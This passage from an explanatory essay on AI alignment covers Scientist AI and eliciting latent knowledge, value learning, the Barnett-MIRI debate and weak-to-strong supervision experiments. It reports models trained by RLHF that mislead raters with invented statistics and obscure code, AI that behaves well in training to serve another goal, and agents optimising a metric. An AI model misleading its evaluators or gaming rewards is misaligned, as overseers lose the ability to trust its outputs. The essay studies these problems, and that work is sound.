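Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the factual reading. They reason that a single fact can explain what many different people say, which makes the account more compact, and that the structure of language should extend the distinction between facts and assertions to subjects with few direct measurements. They present these as premises that need testing. If the premises hold, training favors the factual reading and Theorem 5.2 does not apply. In effect, Scientist AI relies on a preference for simpler explanations. For a system whose concepts differ greatly from ours, that preference could favor a model of human opinion, which may be simpler than a translation of the truth into human terms.

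Bengio and colleagues claim only partial progress on ELK. Their system has to reason through explicit statements in natural language, and the probabilities of those statements feed into its answer, so a plausible story that doesn't support its conclusion should make the answer less accurate. Knowledge the network cannot put into words could still stay hidden, and they accept that ELK is "not fully resolved".

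They argue that their safety result does not need a full solution. They call a predictor dangerous if it would let serious harm past its own safety check. The result bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor by *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny, because causing serious harm would take a long series of coordinated underestimates of risk, and *C* to be modest, because no part of training rewards an answer for its consequences.

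A human simulator is a problem for this argument because its single rule, to answer as people would, produces coordinated underestimates wherever people underestimate a danger. Training on a huge record of human statements also rewards a good model of human opinion. The bound assumes that training does not greatly favour dangerous predictors, so it cannot rule out a human simulator.

The accuracy guarantees cover only claims that are definitely true or false. The data records a statement that torture is wrong only as something somebody said, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system will converge on moral truth. At best, then, Scientist AI would provide the honest answers to factual questions that Christiano's chain of delegation requires, and people would still have to decide what to do with them.

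So far the design is mostly a specification. Bengio and colleagues list what the step that turns raw text into records must achieve, but they do not give a finished algorithm for it. They intend to train the full system from scratch rather than start from an existing language model. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on the new kind of data to see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely, a cheaper experiment that could come sooner. This experiment would bear on ELK only if it included questions that the experimenters can answer correctly but that the people quoted in the data consistently get wrong.

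## Theory: inferring what people value from what they do

An honest reporter would help Bob give better scores, whereas value learning tries to make his scores matter less. A value-learning system treats Bob's ratings, along with everything else he says and does, as evidence about what he wants, and acts on its best estimate. Once it has learned that Bob is swayed by warm, fluent pitches, it discounts the 9 he gives the pitch and hands him the briefing. The system's model of this weakness left Bob worse off when it chose by his score, but now it helps him, and nobody has to confirm that he ended up well informed.

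If this works, it matters much less that the training signal depends only on what evaluators can check (premise 2 of the argument), because an incomplete or even biased signal can still be good evidence. A doctor can learn a lot from a patient who plays down every symptom, if the doctor knows the patient does this.

### Learning a goal by watching

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, the system begins with a range of guesses about what a person wants and revises them after each action *a*:

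P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) × P(θ).

Here θ describes what the person wants, P(θ) is how probable that description seemed beforehand, and P(*a* | θ) is the probability that someone with those wants would do *a*. To calculate P(*a* | θ), the system needs a model of how people's wants lead to actions. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, so that P(*a* | θ) is proportional to e^(λ*Q*), where *Q* is how well the action serves those wants. People act at random if λ is 0, and choose the action with the highest *Q* more reliably as λ grows.

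*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward by watching them and then adopt it as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself. The robot also learns little from watching a person who makes coffee efficiently. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it practice even if a few cups are undrinkable.

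The group, which included Stuart Russell, therefore described a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on θ, but only the human knows θ. The robot always tries to get the human as much reward as possible, but it has to learn what that takes.

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone thinking only of their own turn would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this and starts with no idea of θ would infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, probably well below. It would then make 90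 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 on the first turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's turn. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate reward for either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a simulated human steered a robot around a small grid and the robot then acted alone. Over 500 random settings of θ, demonstrations chosen to teach the robot worked better than demonstrations that only aimed for the highest reward. When they varied λ, the robot's assumption about how rational the human is, the robot did best at moderate values. It learned nothing from the human's moves if it assumed they were random, and if it assumed they were perfect, it couldn't tell apart the many rewards that predicted the same path.

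These games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments had mostly used ten or fewer reward parameters, small grids, and goals such as collecting lemons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning over the robot's beliefs as still too slow while the robot is running, and offers an exact shortcut for problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated rounds. The computation is getting easier, but that doesn't determine what P(*a* | θ) should be.

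### Four accounts of one habit

Suppose a woman reads outrage news on her phone most nights. She may value it, or she may be hooked and would rather have a quiet evening. Suppose also that both explanations give a 95 per cent chance that she reads on any given night, and that the system starts by treating them as equally likely. Each night she reads multiplies the weight of both explanations by 0.95, and each night she skips multiplies both by 0.05, so they remain equally likely however many nights the system observes. The system can predict her clicks extremely well, but it cannot tell from them whether to bring her more news or help her stop.

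What she says about her reading may help the system judge whether she is hooked or contented. Suppose she says she wishes she read less of this stuff. If a hooked reader would say so with probability 0.6 and a contented one with probability 0.1, the chance that she is hooked rises from 50 per cent to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent. But if people say this sort of thing to seem respectable, and both kinds of reader would say it half the time, the chance stays at 50 per cent. The system's conclusion therefore depends on how far it assumes it can trust what people say about themselves.

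Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They call the complete record of what a person would do in every situation a policy, π. A planner, *p*, is whatever turns the person's wants, *R*, into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and limitations. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. Several very different pairs always fit. In the reader's case they look like this:

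| Account | How she chooses | What she wants | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values it | Always picks what she wants most | Whatever she in fact does | Bring more news |
| She is hooked | Mostly sensibly, but gives in to the phone | Quiet evenings, friends, sleep | Help her to stop |
| Pure routine | Does the same things whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
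| Everything reversed | Mostly against her own wants | No quiet, no friends, no sleep | Make her miserable |

The last row reverses both parts of the "hooked" account. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The two minus signs cancel, and the behaviour is identical.

More observation can't separate these pairs, because the theorem holds even when the system knows π perfectly. Any reward is compatible with π, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if nothing narrows down the reward, then whatever the system does, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst shortfall possible.

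Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann tried that. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short instruction computes π from any pair that fits, and another turns π into the "values it" pair or the "pure routine" pair, so those pairs are at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair that fits. The reversed pair needs little more than two added minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

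They conjecture, but could not prove, that the right pair is much more complicated than the silly ones. They argue that a sensible account of someone's biases has to contain many particular facts. For instance, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and within them, and the same person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. The complexity results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

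People do infer one another's wants fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues use one such assumption in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their system treats people as planners who think a little way ahead, act, and then think again, so it can infer what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. The theorem allows this because the researchers specified in advance what kind of mistake to expect.

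### Why better prediction does not settle it

A more capable system will predict people better, but value learning needs more than prediction. Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* explains why. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem, and thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

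If a system only has to do a job as well as a human expert, it can copy the expert, and more accurate prediction makes the copy better. But people hope for systems that choose better than any expert, and a perfect copy reproduces the expert's mistakes. To do better, the system needs a model of which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano calls this model of error "the main affair".

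Ordinary machine learning can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. When a network predicts the wrong word, training corrects it because the text contains the right one. But a network that treats a reader's mistaken habit as a preference can still predict the next click, so nothing in the data corrects it. Christiano did not expect cognitive science to solve this problem either. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped, and if there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it may well be reproductive success rather than the values researchers want to infer.

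He thought that the approach works in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. For example, a car can learn from drivers how to get from one place to another. He doubted that a system could learn to design a city or run a company this way. People would most like something wiser than themselves to do these jobs, which depend on many of the goods that are hard to measure.

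### Wanting things that one cannot see

Even a perfectly rational person would be hard to learn from. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts with an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as high as a similar one without it. The pictures from some other worlds include a news report of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low, so the AI concludes that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

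John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, points out that people act on their estimates of the world but care about the world itself. A woman may want her brother, missing for ten years, to be living happily somewhere, though she will never find out. Her choices reveal something about what she believes, but not how much she cares for people she cannot affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls a similar difficulty the value generalisation problem: people care about far more than they can ever show by acting, so a system has to predict the rest from a small sample.

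Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results would not help much, because they would have to predict what those actions lead to. They might not even have the concepts to do so. For example, someone from before modern biology could hardly have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

People may also value things that don't exist in a more accurate model of the world. Suppose someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that shares this person's picture of the world will try to look after ghosts, but its picture will be wrong. If the AI has a more accurate model, the wish won't apply to anything in it. The same ontology mismatch made it hard to find an honest reporter, but here it affects the AI's goal as well as its answers. Ghosts are an extreme case. Trees, cars and other people seem likely to have counterparts in a better model, but it isn't obvious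 whether "a just society" or "effective control over resources" would.

### Whether knowing what people want is enough

Language models have changed this debate because they learn about people from what people write as well as from what they do. Human writing is full of judgements about who was tempted, who was fooled and who came to regret it. A network trained on enough of it absorbs many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said people share. A current chatbot will give a sensible answer about the woman with the phone, and may suggest asking her.

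In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett took this as evidence that part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than some people expected. He was criticising the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger had warned for years that human values are too complicated to write down. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner describes. The owner's mother is in a burning building, so he wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, and the device throws her out. Giving him a button to reject bad outcomes doesn't help, because a falling beam can kill him before he presses it, and the device counts that as a success.

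GPT-4, the OpenAI model that prompted Barnett's essay, would know that he wanted his mother alive and unhurt. Barnett argued that it could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and that it did so openly, in answer to questions. He thought developers could soon plug such a model into another system as a workable "human value function". He claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify what people value and to get an AI to care about it, and that the first problem was now well on the way to being solved. He said explicitly that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about human values.

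Barnett also discusses Bensinger's older slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Bensinger's point was that people have to write an AI's goal before it is wise, with whatever understanding they have at the time. The AI may later come to understand their intentions perfectly, but this gives it no reason to change unless its original goal includes following those intentions.

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's essay that he had never thought, since 1996, that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values mattered because it made this harder. He wrote that better prediction helps the way smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

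In the debate over who predicted what, one participant observed that the instruction "call GPT and ask it what's good" is very short, so perhaps the complexity of values no longer matters much. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks that it solves alignment. The comparison isn't quite fair because, as a third participant pointed out, a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model built into the system can share everything the system knows. That is a real advantage, but the system still might not act on the answer.

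Soares objected that the hard part had always been finding concepts that remain good when something very powerful optimises for them, not answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does. As in Bob's case, the evaluator's worst error is what counts, and a judge who matches ordinary people on ordinary questions may make very large errors on strange ones. Barnett thought this standard was unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays, which had required only the judgements an ordinary person would make.

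A language model that judges outcomes also needs a source of information about them, a limit that neither man dwells on. The model may correctly rate losing the diamond as bad and still approve the plan with the photograph, because the video shows a diamond. Knowing what people value helps determine what to look for, but it doesn't reveal what happened, and many goods are hard to measure because this is hard to find out.

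The best exchange in the discussion was about why an AI might know what people value without caring about it. One defender of MIRI's view wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but not when it has the wrong preferences. On this view, an AI can be excellent at astrophysics without caring about human welfare. A commenter called 1a3orn replied that if half of the training examples reward the system for doing the right thing, training penalizes bad preferences just as much as bad physics.

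The reply was that an AI with some unrelated goal could score just as highly, because it could work out that behaving well in training would serve that goal. 1a3orn answered that developers control everything the training rewards, and that an AI won't acquire far-reaching goals if nothing in its training encourages them. Both sides have a point, because training can penalise bad preferences only where the evaluator can tell good behaviour from bad. Elsewhere it can't favour a system that cares about people, just as it can't favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

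The assistance game avoids this problem by defining its robot as one that tries to maximise the human's reward. The 2025 version of de Font-Reaulx's paper likewise assumes that the AI aims to maximise whatever it has learned of human values. A designer can build that aim directly into a small planning program, but a chatbot gets its aims from training, which works through scores. Premise 3 therefore still needs an answer for chatbots.

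Vojta Kovarik, another participant, took a more moderate view. He was willing to say that current language models care about people's preferences. For him the question was whether powerful systems would care *robustly*, under far more pressure and without also caring about something else. He named a condition that is useful because people can test it: he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could talk out of their rules, without relying on separate filters.

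### Alignment by default

Wentworth has also made one of the better-known hopeful arguments. In *Alignment By Default*, he estimates that if developers simply continued with deep learning as it is, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of ending up with aligned AI.

Wentworth starts from the observation that networks trained to predict images often end up with a part that responds to trees, even though nobody defines a tree for them. The concept of a tree is a useful summary of part of the world, and anything that has to predict the world efficiently will tend to learn it. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction, and the natural abstraction hypothesis holds that people and AI systems will largely arrive at the same ones. He thought it about 70 per cent likely that systems trained to predict would come to represent human values in a similarly simple way. If so, a system that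 developers then train on a rough proxy for human values could do well by using the representation it already has instead of learning the proxy from scratch. He put the chance of this at 10 to 20 per cent.

The drop from 70 to between 10 and 20 measures the gap between representing human values and pursuing them. A network that represents human values will also represent what raters reward, and training may lead it to aim at that instead. Another participant in the discussion under Barnett's essay added that as a system's world model improves, every goal becomes easier to specify within it, including the bad ones. The right goal needs to be easier to find than its rivals, and a better world model doesn't guarantee that.

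Evidence since 2020 supports the first half of Wentworth's argument better than the second. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal features, and language models handle moral vocabulary with little special effort. But image networks that recognise objects as well as people do can still misclassify a photograph after changes too small for anyone to see, so their concept of a tree can't be quite the same as ours. Wentworth later became more confident, at 85 per cent or more, that the *things* people care about are natural abstractions, but he treated whether human values themselves are natural abstractions as a separate question. A system could share our concepts of friendship, sleep and news and still have no natural way to decide which of them the reader ought to have more of.

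*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that a sufficiently capable AI that is nearly aligned will see that it ought to learn people's values better, and will correct itself. To do this, it must be willing to revise its own goals. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it must also start with roughly the right idea of what counts as evidence about people's values. A system that began with the reversed account of the reader would get better at acting against her wishes as it learned more about her.

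### What people would still have to check

Value learning is still subject to the limit on checking, which now applies to the assumed model of human error. Suppose Bob rates the briefing 7, the leaflet 5 and the pitch 9. A system that takes his ratings at face value will give him the pitch. A system that assumes he overrates one-sided pitches by 7 points and underrates honest briefings by 1 will infer true values of 8 for the briefing, 5 for the leaflet and 2 for the pitch, and give him the briefing. Both assumptions fit his ratings perfectly, so the ratings alone can't establish which is correct.

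This approach can still be useful. People could quiz Bob on Alice's record after he has read fifty different pitches and find out how far their warmth misleads him. If the same weakness affects his response to thousands of other pitches, the system can correct for it without anyone checking each one. A modest amount of laborious checking can then help the system serve Bob better than it would by following his ratings.

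This depends on Bob continuing to make the same kinds of mistake. A correction learned from fifty pitches by human writers may not fit a pitch from a system that has searched through millions for one that works on him. It also depends on having a quiz, which can fairly test whether Bob knows Alice's record but not whether he should vote for her, given the society he hopes for. Somebody would have to decide which of his reactions to count as mistakes, either by writing principles for the system to follow or by trusting what it has learned from human writing. More data about Bob would not show whether they had decided well.

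## Experiments with supervisors weaker than the model

Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues does not determine how much of a supervisor's predictable error a model picks up in real training. To measure this, experimenters need to know the right answers to questions that the supervisor gets wrong. They can then check whether the trained model gives the right answers or repeats the supervisor's errors.

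### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. In their reading task, the model sees a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question, then picks one of two possible answers and argues for it. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

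They tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters instead. Raters in a pilot had typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The correlation between this reward and a rater's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different raters' verdicts.

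After the model's RLHF training, 35 freelancers judged answers to reading questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write tests and run the code. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
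|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance after RLHF. This was not for lack of effort, since they used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The reading model had learned to invent convincing statistics, quote the passage selectively and stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few tests the students thought of.

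For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs fooled people far less often. The reward therefore seemed to be at fault, as in Bob's case.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticised the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the RLHF set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

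The criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the percentages in the table are a poor guide to the effect's usual size. The study still supports the narrower finding that optimising hard against a faulty reward can produce errors that people miss even when they are looking for them, because people did accept more of the wrong outputs that this training produced.

Even with flawless code, the study could not show whether more capable models mislead people more, because its models all had about seven billion parameters. It also could not show that a model knew the right answer while arguing for the wrong one. A detector that reads internal activations had caught a deliberately sabotaged model almost every time, but it did little better than chance here, either because it missed the knowledge or because the model had none. The raters also worked quickly and without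 aids such as a debate between two models.

### A small model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small language model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They reasoned that people supervising a superhuman system would be in roughly the position of a model like GPT-2 supervising GPT-4, and that researchers can study the second situation today.

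They first train the small model on correct answers. It then labels new examples, getting some of them wrong, and a large pretrained model trains on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find its ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50 per cent, of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. A student that reproduced every one of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, would score 60 per cent and recover none of the gap.

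The student outperformed its teacher in almost every setting, an effect that Burns and colleagues named weak-to-strong generalisation. The margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Recovery with plain training | Effect of the most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as science, common sense and ethics | About half, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher | Nearly 80%, when training also rewards confidence |
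| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | From near 0 to over 40%, lower for wider gaps | Better, when models of intermediate size pass the labels up in steps |
| Reward modelling (predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred) | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more, after extra practice at predicting chat text |

Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to judging what people want, and it had by far the poorest recovery. The data came from the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. With the accuracies in the example above, a recovery of 10 per cent would raise the student's accuracy from 60 per cent to only 63 per cent. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They did not determine why recovery was so much poorer for reward modelling than for the language questions.

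The confidence method in the first row trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no, so the student's answers can differ from the teacher's. For the largest students, the student's own answer eventually gets a weight of 0.75. If the teacher gives a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true and the student's answer rounds to "true", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The method works when the student's own answer is right more often than the teacher's label. If the student tended to answer with what people would say, the method would reinforce that tendency.

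### Whether human mistakes are easier to copy

The main objection to this analogy is that a small model makes different kinds of mistakes from a human teacher. A large language model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and predicts human mistakes well, but it has had no particular reason to learn how a small model goes wrong, so the small model's errors may look much like noise to it. Burns and colleagues raised this problem and thought it might make their results look too good.

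*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that larger student models agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging if larger models are better at resisting errors in their training labels. But they may simply find small models hard to imitate, which will not be true of people. The result therefore supports the worry that these experiments may not predict how models will learn from human supervisors.

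To test this, Burns and colleagues compared teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. In one version, the teacher was a simple classifier that used some of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student improved very little on this teacher. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy was the same, and the student did far better than its labels. This matches the theorem's distinction between learnable mistakes and random ones.

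They also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's opinion. The questions and the accuracy of the labels were otherwise unchanged, but average recovery fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent under plain training, and from around 80 per cent to under 5 per cent with the confidence method. This test exaggerates the danger, since copying a word from the question is easier than working out what a person would think.

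The teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the pretrained student's existing knowledge the questions are about, without teaching it anything new. On several of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in their prompts as after full training on correct answers, so this knowledge was easy to elicit.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) further support this reply in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took hundreds of snapshots of the open language models Pythia and OLMo at different points in pretraining and trained each as a student. Early snapshots failed to beat their teachers, but later ones succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Success also correlated with how clearly a model represented high-level concepts in its activations. In their mathematical model, pretraining puts the student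 close enough to the truth for imperfect labels to move it closer, until the teacher's bias stops further progress.

One weakness of the reply is that pretraining text contains many questions like those in the tests, often with good answers from people. Drawing out knowledge that people have already written down may be much easier than drawing out knowledge that no person has. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a small experiment with image models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The teacher was an old image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy. One student reached 64.2 per cent, which closed about 42 per cent of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling of 74.9 per cent. So some knowledge can be drawn out even when it did not appear as answers in the pretraining data.

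The other weakness, which is more serious for premise 3, is that pretraining makes both the truth and human opinion about the truth easy to draw out. The reply shows that training could find a direct translator, but a human simulator may be at least as easy to find. Experiments with small models as teachers cannot show which one training on human labels would find.

### Learning only from easy cases

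A supervisor who cannot judge hard cases could correctly label easy ones and train the model on only those. This was the plan for training the SmartVault's reporter. Researchers hope that a model trained this way will also get the hard cases right, which they call easy-to-hard generalisation.

Chess puzzles allow a clean test because each has a difficulty rating based on how well people do on it. Burns and colleagues trained models only on puzzles below a certain rating, with cut-offs between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language questions, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though including harder examples generally helped. The training labels contained no mistakes, so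 label errors cannot explain the shortfall.

Real questions differ from such test sets in ways that could make the problem worse. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes datasets built to include some of these differences. Some have a feature other than truth that stands out strongly in the text, some have unbalanced training examples, and some have questions that the model cannot answer. All the prompting and probing methods tested did worse when another feature stood out, and combining several methods only partly helped. Earlier evaluations used tidier datasets, so they may have been too optimistic. Human approval is one feature that could easily stand out, because it nearly always coincides with truth on easy questions.

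### When a student can exceed its teacher

A model trained to match labels that contain errors can end up more accurate than the labels, which seems odd at first. Since 2023, theorists have explained this in models simple enough to solve exactly. In most of their explanations, something keeps the student from fully matching its teacher.

One such obstacle is limited training time. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which only the last layer learns. The teacher errs because it is too narrow, and the much wider student learns the broad pattern of the teacher's labels before their finer irregularities. If training stops at the right moment, the student's error can fall to about the square of the teacher's. On a scale where ignoring the labels gives an error of 1, a teacher's error of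 0.1 could become roughly 0.01. Their lower bound rules out any greater improvement. If training never stops, the student reproduces the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, and attributes the main limits to the teacher's quality and the objective of matching the teacher.

Limiting the number of labels can also let a student outperform its teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) let both models train to completion, and even give them the same capacity. In many conditions the student still does better, but only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. It learns too little of the truth from too few labels and picks up the teacher's noise from too many. They cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues,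 in which adding more labels from the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

More labels from the same mistaken supervisor can make the student worse, whereas more data nearly always helps in ordinary machine learning. The range of label counts that works depends on the size and form of the supervisor's errors, which the overseer may not know.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits. Their student is linear, so it can represent only certain patterns. It inherits in full the errors that fit those patterns and filters out the rest. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

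Li and Cai prove that an overseer who knows no correct answers cannot, in general, determine whether a student will be more or less accurate than its supervisor. They construct two possible truths that are both consistent with everything the overseer could observe, including all the supervisors' labels and every student trained on them. Under one, a student of the first supervisor has a squared error of 4.25 and the supervisor has 3.25, so the student is worse. Under the other, the student's error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25, so the student is better. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the overseer could not determine which is true. Some correct labels would be enough, and the number needed depends on how much the supervisors leave unresolved, not on the size of the student.

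These results come from learners much simpler than language models, but they suggest that the student is most likely to lose its advantage over the supervisor when the supervisor's error is simple, consistent and easy for the student to represent. Bob's weakness for warm, fluent pitches looks like an error of this kind.

### Learning which labels to trust

If some of the teacher's labels are bad, an overseer could try to keep only the good ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes using several weak models together to identify reliable labels when the new questions differ from those the weak models were trained on.

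Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from a single teacher's internal activations whether a label is correct. The network learns from one set of questions with known answers and then scores labels on other sets. The researchers then train the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

On five sets of multiple-choice questions, a teacher with one billion parameters averaged 43.1 per cent. The student, with 13 billion, scored 73.8 per cent before this training. Training on a random selection of the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 74.7 per cent. Training on the trusted labels raised it to 80.9 per cent, close to the 81.2 per cent it reached with correct labels. In mathematics, labels from a teacher that was right less than 5 per cent of the time still gave students about nine-tenths of the benefit of correct labels.

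Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's performance, so their figures are not comparable with the PGR of 2023. By the older formula, the 13-billion-parameter student would have recovered 81 per cent of the gap before seeing any labels, because it was already so far ahead of its teacher. A high PGR can therefore partly reflect what the student could do before training.

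Trust functions also need correct answers to learn from. They worked well on new questions of the same form, but did worse when the form changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. And they rely on the teacher's activations, which are easy to record when the teacher is a network. Nobody can record Bob's activations this way, so an overseer would need some other sign of when his ratings are wrong.

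### Agents that optimised the metric

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same research problem to AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were given the goal of raising PGR. Each agent could propose ideas, train models and share its findings with the others. The teacher and student were small open models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters respectively, and their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

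Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. Learning preferences from a weak teacher, which Burns and colleagues had found particularly difficult, seemed nearly solved on this dataset.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, resembles the models of human error that value learning needs. It estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. It then applies Bayes' rule:

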